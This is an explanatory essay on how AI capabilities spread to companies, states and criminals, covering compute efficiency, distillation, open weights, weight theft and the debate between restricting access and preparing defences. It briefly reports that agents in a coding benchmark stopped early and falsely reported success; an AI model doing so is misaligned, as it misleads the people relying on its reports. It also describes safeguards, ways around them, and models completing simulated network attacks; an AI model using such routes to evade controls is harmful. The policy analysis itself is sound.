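# How AI capabilities below superhuman level spread through markets, black markets and states

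## What spreads, and by which routes

AI capabilities spread when an ability that first appears in one company's best model becomes available to other companies, governments, criminals and private individuals. A handful of developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable AI models at any given time, called frontier models. To train one, a developer uses an enormous amount of computation to process text, images and other data and adjust a very large set of numbers (the model's parameters, or weights) until the outputs are useful. The first model to reach a new level of ability is expensive, but later models that reach the same level cost less, and those who cannot afford to train one can often rent, download or steal one.

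Most of the capabilities that spread this way are ordinary and welcome, but current systems can also help people break into computer networks, run frauds, monitor whole populations or plan attacks. The spread of such dangerous capabilities to more actors is usually called proliferation, a term also used in arms control. Welcome and dangerous capabilities often come in the same model. A model that finds software flaws, for example, can help engineers repair them and thieves break in.

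### Below superhuman level

A system below superhuman level does not exceed the best humans across most intellectual work, but it may exceed them at particular tasks, and by autumn 2026 several systems did. Microsoft's diagnostic system MAI-DxO, in which several AI agents ask questions, order tests and debate a case like a panel of doctors, reached the right diagnosis in 83% of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Doctors who could consult textbooks and online sources managed 36%, according to Qubit's *Sokkal pontosabban diagnosztizál bonyolult eseteket a Microsoft AI-rendszere, mint a háziorvosok* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the study. The comparison slightly favours the software, since these doctors were generalists and such cases normally go to specialists. GPT-5, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 78.9% without Microsoft's multi-agent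 system, so most of the skill was already available in a product on general sale.

Frontier models of the same season still fail at long series of connected tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) tested nine of them on 69 software projects, each a chain of 5 to 15 substantial requests in which every step builds on the model's own earlier code. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, completed the whole chain in 18.5% of attempts, and 38 of the 69 projects were not completed by any model. Failing agents often stopped early and reported success.

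So a system can diagnose better than a family doctor in written tests and still be unable to finish a software project. How dangerous it is depends less on its average performance across tasks than on whether it is good at something that hurts people.

### Availability and adoption

MAI-DxO also shows how long it can take to get from a test result to regular use. Microsoft is trying the system at a Boston hospital. Patients there receive their usual care, and those who consent also talk to the AI. Researchers then compare its recommendations with the doctors' decisions. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, expects major deployments in 2027, according to *Microsoft says its AI shows ‘higher diagnostic accuracy’ than doctors in tests* (2026).

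A capability is available when an actor can obtain and run it, and adopted when people and organisations use it regularly. A hospital or bank can take years to adopt a capability after it becomes available, because it has to settle who is liable for mistakes, connect the system to old records, satisfy a regulator, retrain staff and find the budget.

An attacker can skip most of that list. A fraud crew has no compliance department and no patients to protect, and it can tolerate a failure rate that would force a medical product off the market. If it uses an AI system to write to ten thousand people and fools ten of them, it may well make a profit. One competent person with a working tool is enough to start, and nobody else has to change how they work.

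Attackers face obstacles too. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, named several in December 2026, as Mathur reported in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*: an attacker has to contend with the provider's safeguards and monitoring, get into the target's network, and avoid or outpace any security team on watch. Some misusers are also slow to put AI to use. A government that wants to watch its whole population has to buy equipment, join up databases and train officials, which makes it more like the hospital than the fraud crew. The people who defend networks mostly work inside slow organisations as well. Attackers and defenders may get access to the same model on the same day but start using it at very different times.

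### A fixed capability and a moving frontier

For a smaller developer, "catching up" can mean matching the best current model, which keeps improving, or reaching a fixed capability, such as the ability to complete a given attack on a given network.

AISI's tests show the frontier of AI capability advancing during 2026. In April, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. By December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described two OpenAI models that had completed a much harder test, an attack on a simulated company with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had failed every attempt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its completed runs and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12.

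The harder test also became about 60% less expensive to pass. GPT-6 Astra needed a median of 42.6 hours and $429 for each success, while GPT-6.2 Astra needed 15.4 hours and $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

These results are not a reliable forecast of real break-ins, because the models ran without their safeguards, no human defenders were on duty, and a configuration error let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. Those conditions held for both models, so they have little effect on the comparison of costs. A more important qualification is that $168 is the price of running a model that OpenAI had already trained, and both models belong to the same company. The capability had not yet spread to anyone, but an actor who obtained such a model would now pay less to run it.

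A model can trail the frontier and still be capable enough for a particular use. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026) reported a test of 100 scientific programming tasks in which Claude Opus 5.5 improved on an expert's program in 86 cases and GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, did so in 67. Each model had one try at each task, so the counts are rough. Claude clearly did better, but someone who only wanted to beat the expert could have used the free model most of the time. Similarly, the existence of a better model does not protect a company whose network resembles AISI's simulation unless someone uses that model to defend the network.

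### Why access widens while the leaders stay ahead

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explained how both kinds of movement come from one cause. Their argument starts from what money buys. A developer invests $i$ dollars in computation. The price performance of hardware, $f_h$, determines how many operations $b$ those dollars buy, and the efficiency of the training algorithms, $f_a$, determines how much performance $p$ the operations yield:

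$$b = f_h(i), \qquad p = f_a(b), \qquad \text{so} \qquad p = f_a(f_h(i)) = f_c(i)$$

The combined function $f_c$ is called compute efficiency. Chips do more computation per dollar and algorithms become more efficient, so the same investment gives more performance next year than this year: $f_c^{\,t+1}(i) > f_c^{\,t}(i)$.

On a graph of AI performance against spending, the curve rises to the right, and progress lifts the whole curve. A given level of performance then costs less to reach, so more actors can afford it. This is the access effect. The largest spenders also get higher performance for the same money, which is the performance effect. The two effects arrive together because they come from the same shift in the curve. The claims that AI is spreading to everyone and that it is concentrating in a few firms can therefore both be true.

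The cost of reaching a given level of AI performance has fallen steeply. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better algorithms halved the computation needed for a set accuracy in image recognition every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these rates imply that the cost of a fixed result falls about 3.6-fold a year. The cost of training one image classifier fell at close to that rate, from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, or a bit under fourfold a year. The paper's evidence for language models is weaker. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in computation in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. If that claim is right, the cost fell a little over threefold a year.

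Pilz and colleagues then follow an unnamed "Capability X" through three kinds of actor. A large investor, who spends heavily to advance the frontier, gets it first. A secondary actor, such as a company with a moderate budget, trains a model with X later, when the large investor already has something stronger. Eventually an individual can afford X too. In *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, Heim and Pilz stress that this happens even if the leaders share nothing. They use the term "critical period" for the time before many others can reproduce a capability.

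In this invented example, a dangerous capability costs $100 million to train when it first appears, and the cost falls by two-thirds each year. The list of possible payers below is a guess about budgets, not a claim that any such group has trained such a model. The last column shows how much a leader who spends $100 million every year would have had to spend in year 0 to get the same result.

| Year | Cost of the fixed capability | Who might be able to pay | What the leader's $100 million is worth in year-0 spending |
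|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | A few frontier developers, rich states | $100 million |
| 1 | $33 million | Other large technology firms, well-funded start-ups, many governments | $300 million |
| 2 | $11 million | Mid-sized companies, smaller states, perhaps the largest criminal enterprises | $900 million |
| 3 | $3.7 million | Small AI companies, groups of universities | $2.7 billion |
| 4 | $1.2 million | A single laboratory, a wealthy individual, a successful fraud ring | $8.1 billion |

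The middle columns show the access effect, and the last column shows the performance effect. By year 4, the capability costs about as much as a house in an expensive city, while the leader is working at a level that would have cost $8.1 billion at the start.

Real followers probably do worse than the table shows, because it counts only computation. Pilz and colleagues point out that large training runs also take rare engineering skill. Leaders keep their best methods secret, too. OpenAI published the architecture and data behind GPT-2 in 2019, but almost nothing of the kind for GPT-4 in 2023. Leaders also raise their budgets, from $4.6 million for GPT-3 to a reported figure of up to $100 million for GPT-4, so their lead can grow even as old capabilities get cheaper.

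Leading developers may not always stay ahead, for two reasons. Where performance has a ceiling, followers catch up, as they did with software that reads handwritten digits, which has been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s. Some dangerous tools may also be cheap to develop from the start, so a small laboratory could build one first. AlphaFold, a leading system for predicting the structure of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation that GPT-3 did, and Pilz and colleagues warn that similar biological tools could matter for weapons.

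### The routes

People of modest means don't have to wait until they can afford to train a model, because hardly anybody trains the model they use. If the table is extended at a threefold fall each year, the cost of a $100 million capability takes more than ten years to come down to $1,000. But that calculation covers only *independent reproduction*, in which another developer trains its own model to the same level. Capabilities spread by at least five other routes, and most of them are faster.

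*Hosted access* means using a model through a website, an app or a programming interface while the model stays on the provider's servers. The provider can charge for access, refuse requests, monitor users and cut them off.

*Resale* happens when someone with hosted access passes it on to others, with or without the provider's consent. The provider sees the reseller's account but may not know who is using it.

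*Distillation* is training one model on the outputs of another so that the new model gains some of the original's abilities. Someone with hosted access to a model can collect enough of its answers to train a rival outside the provider's control, without needing a copy of the original.

*Open-weight release* means a developer publishes a model's trained parameters, as Meta did with Llama 2 in 2023, so that anyone can download, run and modify them. No one can recall the copies once they have been downloaded. On cyber tasks, AISI found that recent open-weight models performed like closed frontier models released only four to seven months earlier.

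*Theft* gives the same parameters to anyone who breaks into the developer's systems or recruits an insider. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

The routes differ most in how much control the original developer keeps. A developer that hosts its model can withdraw access later, but it loses that option once the model is openly released or stolen. New users then pay only to run the model, which may cost hundreds of dollars, compared with millions for training.

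### Three responses

Some people want to keep the most dangerous capabilities behind controls for as long as possible, by offering hosted access only to vetted users, guarding model weights and limiting who can buy AI chips. Others expect the capabilities to spread whatever anyone does, and want to use the time before that happens, which the policy researcher Helen Toner calls an adaptation buffer, to build better defences. A third group favours open release, arguing that defenders, researchers and poorer countries need these models too, and that secrecy concentrates power in a few companies and states while determined attackers find a substitute. Many people combine these views, and favour different approaches for cyberattack and biology.

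Much of their disagreement is about facts. If a withheld capability appears elsewhere within five months, restriction delays its spread by at most five months, and someone has to show that defenders use that time better than attackers do. If black markets and state programmes get round the controls, the delay is shorter. If the systems add little to what a capable criminal could already do, there may be little worth delaying, and openness does less harm than its critics fear. All sides cite earlier technologies, from encryption to nuclear weapons, but draw opposite lessons. They also disagree about whether the risk grows gradually or arrives at a threshold. Gradual growth leaves time to release a model, watch what happens and correct course, but if the risk arrives at a threshold, the first serious mistake could come before anyone has learned from a smaller one.

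## The case for restricting access to dangerous capabilities

People who want to restrict access to AI worry about a short list of abilities, mainly designing pathogens and attacking power grids or water systems, that could let a few people do the kind of damage that used to require a state. They rarely object to the spread of chatbots, coding assistants or diagnostic software. They usually call their policy nonproliferation.

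### The argument in steps

One of the clearest summaries of their reasoning comes from an opponent. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, breaks it into five steps, roughly these:

1. AI is becoming more capable, including at programming and scientific research.
2. At some point it could make hugely destructive attacks much easier to carry out.
3. The world contains enough malicious people that some will try.
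4. Society can't reliably stop them at present, and a single success could kill thousands or even millions.
5. So the only way to manage the risk is to prevent widespread access to the models that could help them.

Toner accepts the first four steps but rejects the fifth, which is a big jump from the others. If defences are not ready, one obvious response is to prepare them. The argument also needs the premise that defences against these particular attacks will stay behind.

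In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue for limiting access to a technology with both peaceful and harmful uses only where it favours attackers over defenders and the harm could be catastrophic. If it favours defenders, they think everyone should have it. If it favours attackers but the harm stays local, they call the case debatable. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

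They put biology in that last group because a pathogen copies itself while researchers are looking for a treatment, and many viruses still have no cure. They include infrastructure because of what they call patch lag. Known flaws in a water plant's software often stay open for years because the plant can't stop running to install a repair or the company that wrote the software has gone out of business. They concede that flaws are fixed sooner in frequently updated software, such as the Chrome browser. A tool that found flaws only in browsers might therefore pass their test, but a tool that can find flaws in browsers would probably also find them in the water plant's software.

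The example given for the third step is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with limited expertise. It released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring over 5,000.

### Easy nukes

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the argument its most general form in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), which compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

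In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Luckily, a bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. In his main example, Bostrom supposes that a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. Szilard could not have persuaded other physicists to keep quiet without telling them why, which would have spread the secret. A government could have closed the physics departments, but the students would have tried to guess the reason. It could have confiscated glass and batteries, but people would have hidden some. In Bostrom's optimistic version, many cities are destroyed and the survivors live without electricity under constant police surveillance.

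Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret, no institution can reliably make states cooperate, and human motives vary widely. A few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so would harm them greatly.

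He thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to this group. Take exactly one in a million, for illustration, and suppose that $N$ people chosen at random can use some terrible capability. The chance that at least one of them is willing to use it is

$$P = 1 - (1 - 10^{-6})^N$$

If each person with access to a capability independently has a one-in-a-million chance of misusing it, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.1% with a thousand people, 63% with a million, and above 99.99% with ten million. Halving access from ten million people to five million leaves the chance above 99%, so a restriction has to cut the number of users enormously before it does much good. Bostrom similarly argues that halving the "apocalyptic residual", the people motivated to destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves, might lower the risk by only 5 or 10%.

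The danger of wide access also depends on the weapon. If five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive. If the same team could make a pathogen that killed billions, Bostrom expects civilisation would probably fall within a few years. This is largely why advocates of restriction prioritise biology.

Bostrom himself doubts that limiting access is a general solution, because it doesn't work when the ingredients are as common as glass rather than scarce. The general remedy he identifies is much more drastic. It combines policing good enough to stop almost any individual plot with a global authority able to bind states. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI systems monitor in real time, and he calculates that this would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1% of world output. The risks he lists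 include despotism and a world government that nobody can correct. He doesn't judge whether the protection would be worth it, and he regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should confidently reject it.

The case for restricting access to AI depends largely on how hard it is to obtain a capable model. Training one requires scarce chips, but a finished model can be copied over the internet.

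### Chips, secrets and safeguards

Hendrycks and colleagues are best known for arguing that a great power that seems close to dominating the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, and that this threat will deter it. Their nonproliferation programme deals with terrorist groups and small pariah states, whose intentions are harder to influence, so it aims to limit what they can do. A reader can accept either proposal without the other.

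The programme begins with *compute security*, which treats advanced AI chips much as governments treat enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence that names the chips, the buyer and any planned transfer. Inspectors would check that the chips were still in the declared data centre. A chip can also work out its location to within tens or hundreds of kilometres by measuring how long signals take to arrive from known places, and it could shut down in the wrong country. It could also require regular electronic permission to keep working. Hendrycks and colleagues expect these features to reduce smuggling but not end it.

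The justification given for focusing on chips is a correlation of over 95% between the computation used to train a model and its scores on standard tests. This is good evidence that a terrorist group without chips won't train a frontier model, but much weaker evidence that the group can't run a model someone else has trained.

*Information security* is meant to keep finished models out of such hands. Companies would vet staff more closely and limit access to model weights to people who need it, and intelligence agencies would warn them about likely attackers. Hendrycks and colleagues don't think a company can keep out a superpower's spies. They write that at most US AI companies a double-digit percentage of researchers are Chinese nationals, and that removing them would drive talent abroad. They aim instead to stop well-funded terrorists and insiders who might leak a model on principle. They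 worry even more about deliberate publication, so they want an international ban on releasing the weights of any model that matches an expert virologist.

Hosted models need *AI safeguards*. The provider can monitor accounts, train the model to refuse dangerous requests, and filter its inputs and outputs. Identity checks like those at banks would let the provider help a verified virologist while refusing an anonymous newcomer. Every safeguard has weaknesses, but an attacker has to get past all of them, and some systems have withstood tens of thousands of attempts before one succeeded. Governments would test the safeguards, and developers would be presumed partly liable if someone used their model to cause serious harm. The three prefer this liability rule to licensing because good practice changes too fast for most agencies to keep up.

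The computer scientist Stephen Casper is similarly optimistic about well-protected hosted models. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), he said that a developer who uses all available safeguards can make a model very secure against consistent misuse, though not perfectly so. He expects a very large AI-enabled terrorist incident (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage) to come from an open-weight model or a poorly protected hosted one. No such attack has happened yet, so his forecast is untested. If he is right, the virologist ban matters more than further improvements to already well-guarded models.

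### Dangers nobody has listed

A ban on expert virologist models works only if someone knows to test for virology. The journalist Derek Thompson is more worried about abilities that nobody anticipates. Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, discusses the claim by computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology" like electricity, cars and the internet. He finds that the economy so far fits their view, and he grants that with normal technologies, attackers and defenders reach a new balance without destroying the world. But he takes seriously the possibility that AI, unlike cars, will soon build better versions of itself, and then the old pattern may not hold.

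Thompson concluded that AI is abnormal. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, who answered him in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, he argues that AI's abilities emerge in ways even its developers don't foresee, and that it could quickly become dangerous in many new fields. Treating AI as abnormal, Thompson wrote, "compels the government to create extraordinary regulations" that stop companies from selling products that are too dangerous. Anthropic had already held back its Mythos model without being forced to. In April 2026, Thompson described the company's claim that the model was too dangerous for the broader public.

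Only part of this argument depends on AI that improves itself. Present systems can also have surprising abilities, and developers' capability thresholds, which trigger stronger safeguards, only help with abilities that somebody thought to test. If Thompson is right, a government needs a general power to halt a release, because a list of forbidden abilities won't be enough. Kapoor and Narayanan complain that he never says what the restrictions would be. This vagueness is hard to avoid, because nobody can write a precise rule about an unidentified danger, but it also makes it easy for a government to use the power more broadly than intended.

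### What rivals might agree on

If only one country restricts its models, attackers can use another country's. Advocates of restriction therefore need China and the United States to cooperate, and Hendrycks and colleagues think self-preservation is reason enough for them to do so. The United States worked with both the Soviet Union and China on nuclear, chemical and biological arms while regarding them as adversaries. After the Soviet collapse, it helped contain the danger from unsecured uranium and chemical weapons in Russia. By the same reasoning, the United States should want China to keep track of its AI chips.

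Participants in a US-China dialogue that the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run since 2019 worked out what cooperation might involve. In Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors*, Kyle Chan proposes common safety guidelines, so that an attacker can't pick whichever country's models are more permissive. The two governments would also share information about people who had tried to misuse AI. A hotline would help if a group attacked one country and made the attack look like the other's work.

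The Chinese contributors, Qi Haotian and Zheng Lefeng, agree that the threat is real and shared. Qi wants any agreement to target specific dangerous uses, and he warns that broad limits on the spread of AI would hold back poorer countries. Zheng also opposes withholding technology across the board. He considers a deal between the United States and China necessary but far from sufficient, since attackers would look for the least regulated system anywhere. The two governments' first official AI talks, in Geneva in May 2024, produced nothing substantive. Later that year, their presidents agreed that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Zheng calls this largely symbolic but takes it as a sign that agreement is possible.

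Cooperation on safety guidelines and information about terrorists looks easier, because neither side gives up much. Chips will be harder. Hendrycks and colleagues illustrate smuggling with chips that a facility in Singapore reroutes to China, so chip controls meant to stop terrorists would also hold back China, whose help they need. Verification is another problem. Michael O'Hanlon, an American contributor, points out that computers and biological laboratories lack the large, distinctive sites that make arms control easier, and that inspection rules for the Biological Weapons Convention have been hard to establish.

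### How long a restriction can last

Toner's main objection is that a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper. She asks readers to imagine a nuclear bomb that needed less uranium every year. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. With AI, she says, a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip in a laptop a couple of years later. A regime that tried to keep restricting the capability would have to watch more and more people while stopping fewer of them, and would drift towards the surveillance that Bostrom described.

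Kapoor and Narayanan object that nonproliferation rests on a single chokepoint. One breakthrough that made training cheaper could defeat it, and the damage would be worse in a country that had neglected its other defences. The programme has three parts that guard different routes to a dangerous model, but publication bypasses most of them together. If people can download an equally capable model for free, they don't need to steal one or fool an identity check, and only the hardware to run it is left to control. The objection is strong where the danger is an open release by a developer outside the regime, but has less force where the danger is a customer trying to trick a hosted model.

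The best reply is that a restriction doesn't have to last to be useful. Toner herself supports limited efforts to delay wide availability, and she values the months or years between a new frontier model and its open equivalents. She says that many advocates of nonproliferation, when pressed, want something like a delay of a year or two before open release. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access might help in the short run. Bostrom thinks that even if every bad technology is bound to arrive, a short delay can help, particularly if the protective technology arrives first.

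This version holds up fairly well against both objections. A two-year restriction can end before it becomes intrusive, and a chokepoint that fails in the third year has still provided two years of delay. But anyone who adopts this version gives up the claim that nonproliferation is the *only* way to manage the risk. It also fits poorly with the premise that attackers keep their advantage, because if no defence against an engineered pathogen is coming, a delay only postpones the attack. The delay has some value for the people who live through those years, but an advocate who wants more than that has to name the defences that will be ready when the restriction ends.

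### Proposals since mid-2026

By 2026, the US government was restricting access on its own authority. It ordered Anthropic to suspend non-US persons' access to its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos 5, on national-security grounds, according to The Spectator's *Trump is treating AI like a nuclear bomb*. Nationality is a crude test of intent, because such an order would block a hospital's security engineer in Lyon while letting an American extremist keep an account. Leicht's *Locked Down* reported with some alarm that US officials were also considering restricting open-source AI and limiting frontier models to trusted partners. He observes that officials often partly reverse these moves, but that part of the restriction usually remains and control becomes more concentrated.

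Outside government, much of the attention has gone to open-weight models and the sites that distribute them. *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper et al., Belfer Center, 2026) examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could each contribute to an attack, and makes nine falsifiable predictions. In October, the British non-profit Tech Against Terrorism called for independent safety benchmarks, safeguards that are harder to remove, and restrictions on distributing modified models. Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, replied that some of these recommendations could undermine open research, according to Yeni Şafak's *Most AI models fail terrorism safety tests*.

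Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help after a model's release if they apply at the right chokepoints. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier models in ways that independent auditors can check. Lopez Conte (2026), in *Open-source AI and its implications for international security*, an analysis for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, writes that policy has not yet caught up with the spread of open models among malicious groups.

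## The case for preparing society

A restriction that lasts a year or two is useful only as far as people use the time to prepare. Toner thinks policy on AI misuse should focus mainly on that preparation. She expects indefinite restriction to fail because costs are falling, but she also criticises opponents of restriction who make this argument and propose nothing else. Someone still has to protect power grids if AI that can help novices attack them is going to spread.

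### The adaptation buffer

Toner's adaptation buffer is the period in which people already know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI, but most attackers can't do it yet. She thinks the limited delay in open release that she already supports would lengthen this period, and so would better forecasting of dangerous capabilities, because preparation could start earlier. Such forecasts can draw on uplift trials, in which a company measures how much its model helps people with the work of making a biological weapon. In April 2025, Toner thought it was already clear that models would soon help novices make known pathogens, and that the time to prepare had therefore begun.

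Suppose, for illustration, that testers can forecast a capability six months before any frontier model has it, and that an open-weight model has it six months after the frontier model's release. The buffer is then twelve months. Delaying the open release by two months would extend it to fourteen. Forecasting the capability two months earlier would do the same without restricting anyone. Neither would give enough time to a water company that needs three years to replace its control software.

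For cyberattacks, Toner would use the buffer to teach infrastructure operators what attacks to expect and help them change their practices. She also wants recovery plans for an attack that disrupts the whole economy, and defensive software built with the best available models. For biology, she lists checks on synthetic DNA orders, drugs and vaccines that work against many pathogens, stocks of protective equipment and better monitoring for outbreaks. Much of this doesn't involve AI. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these measures as a sketch. She treats giving defenders newer models than attackers have as one part of the strategy. Some people argue that this alone would let defenders win, and she thinks it can work to some extent in some cases.

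The main advantage of defences is that they work no matter how the attacker got the model. Export controls don't prevent the use of a stolen copy, and account monitoring can't detect the misuse of a downloaded one, but once a flaw is repaired, no attacker can exploit it. Some defences would be worth having even if an AI attack never came. For example, a backup generator also keeps a hospital running when a storm cuts the power.

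Toner doesn't promise that this will be enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and conflict between states, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Even a single threat could arrive before defences are ready. For example, someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, which would leave almost no buffer. She also excludes loss of control, where the danger comes from an AI system that people can no longer direct. Societies have plenty of experience with people misusing new tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

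Her argument also doesn't rule out controls aimed at the frontier. She says export controls can't stop someone from running eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many actors build the enormous clusters that train the newest models.

By mid-2026 some governments seemed to share her starting point, at least for cyberattacks. In June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning about AI-driven threats. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, reads the warning as a sign that the agencies accept that nobody can now restrict powerful hacking capabilities to benign users.

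### Avoid, defend, remedy

Toner leaves open how a government would find the right measures. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had proposed a method the year before, in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024). They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI without changing which AI capabilities exist or how far they have spread. They compare it to preparing for the warming that emissions cuts don't prevent.

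The method follows a chain of events. Someone develops a capability, it spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes a first harm, and wider damage follows. Restriction limits development and spread, while adaptation addresses the later steps. *Avoidance* makes the dangerous use harder or more costly, *defence* makes it less likely to cause the first harm, and *remedy* limits the damage that follows.

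One example is a small terrorist group that uses AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as a power grid. The dangerous use is the attempt to break in, the first harm is the loss of power, and the wider damage includes deaths in hospitals and economic losses. Avoidance could mean international agreements to trace and prosecute cyberterrorists, or better detection of intruders before they act. For defence, operators could use AI to find and repair flaws, and warn one another about attacks. Remedies include backup power for hospitals, compensation for victims and a rehearsed plan for restarting the grid.

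To choose among these measures and keep them current, a society has to go round a three-step cycle:

1. *Assess the risk.* Tests before a model's release can show that AI is getting better at finding flaws in software. Incident reports can show later whether attackers are using it. Bernardi and colleagues cite two US government research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, which invested in hardening infrastructure because they expected AI tools for finding flaws to spread.
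2. *Compare possible responses.* A government might weigh generators against faster software repair by asking how much protection each gives for the money, and how much each gets in the way of useful activity.
3. *Carry out the best ones and measure the results.* If a drill shows that restarting the grid takes three days and the hospitals have fuel for two, the cycle starts again with a known gap.

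Bernardi and colleagues define resilience as the capacity to keep doing this. By that definition, a country with a full warehouse of protective equipment but nobody watching for new threats is not very resilient.

The framework is good at producing options but doesn't rank them, and the paper doesn't claim that the measures in its examples would work. It presents adaptation as a complement to restriction, and one of its recommendations is to release new models in stages so that society has more time to adapt. It also gives reasons to expect adaptation to be slow. Countries took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, and AI develops faster and does harm in less obvious ways.

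### What counts as extraordinary

Kapoor and Narayanan draw a sharper contrast between preparation and restriction. In their 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they give three marks of an "extraordinary" government intervention. It is precautionary, meaning it restricts people because of a harm nobody has yet demonstrated. It limits the freedom of people who are not directly responsible for the harm, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse. And it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order. An intervention can be extraordinary without having all three marks, but the more it has, the stronger the justification it needs. They consider chip export controls a modest intervention and government licensing of model releases a much more serious one.

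They argue that restriction is brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, and they contrast AI with nuclear weapons. Keeping those from spreading has taken international inspectors, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation. It was feasible only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. AI has no equivalent, they argue, since the core techniques are well known and rivals can match a frontier model within months. Chips come closest, but only for training. A government determined to stop the spread would have to control open-weight models, then hosted access to capable ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers may publish. It would face the same choice again with the next powerful digital technology. If defences are spread across many institutions, no single breakthrough defeats them all. The companies that fought internet worms, for example, paid people to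 report flaws and improved their software without limiting who could own a computer.

The three marks separate the two policies less clearly than Kapoor and Narayanan suggest. They want better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, and compulsory screening would have two of the marks. It would be a precaution against an AI-assisted attack that has not happened, and it would burden firms that have done nothing wrong. Resilience may spare AI companies, as they say, but it still burdens someone. The real difference is the size of the burden, since a screening rule adds a check to a sale, while a ban on a model removes the product for everyone.

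They describe governments' work on resilience as underwhelming, even on measures that both sides support. Preparation needs legislation, funding, cooperation between agencies and early-warning systems, and they admit that the US federal government is not known for competence at such things. Restriction needs only an executive order, and it puts the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find morally satisfying. This explains the neglect well, but it also counts against their recommendation. A government that is too slow to prepare may still be able to restrict, and restriction could then prevent more harm, even if preparation would be the better policy when carried out.

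### What it asks of defenders, and who pays

Schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies are among the places they list as under-defended. Most have old equipment and few security staff. Nouri (2025), in *To defend against malicious AI*, writes that small utilities, school systems and local governments need public support, tested tools and step-by-step guidance for installing them. He adds that before adopting a defensive product, they want some assurance that it will protect them.

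Such assurance is still scarce. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* (2026), from a Washington think tank, urges every organisation that uses software to strengthen its defences, ideally within a few months. But it finds that the best results for AI-enabled defence still come from pilots and controlled settings, and expects severe vulnerability until the new systems are fully in place. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a policy analysis published after Anthropic announced Mythos, says the central risk is that defenders can't keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives and face fewer barriers to automating their work. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* adds that new models have sped up the discovery of flaws but not their repair.

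Much of the money announced in 2026 came from AI developers or foundations linked to them. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave early access to Mythos to selected organisations, including non-profit groups that secure open-source software, and donated $4 million, according to Just Security. The founding partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google and Microsoft, which needed little help.

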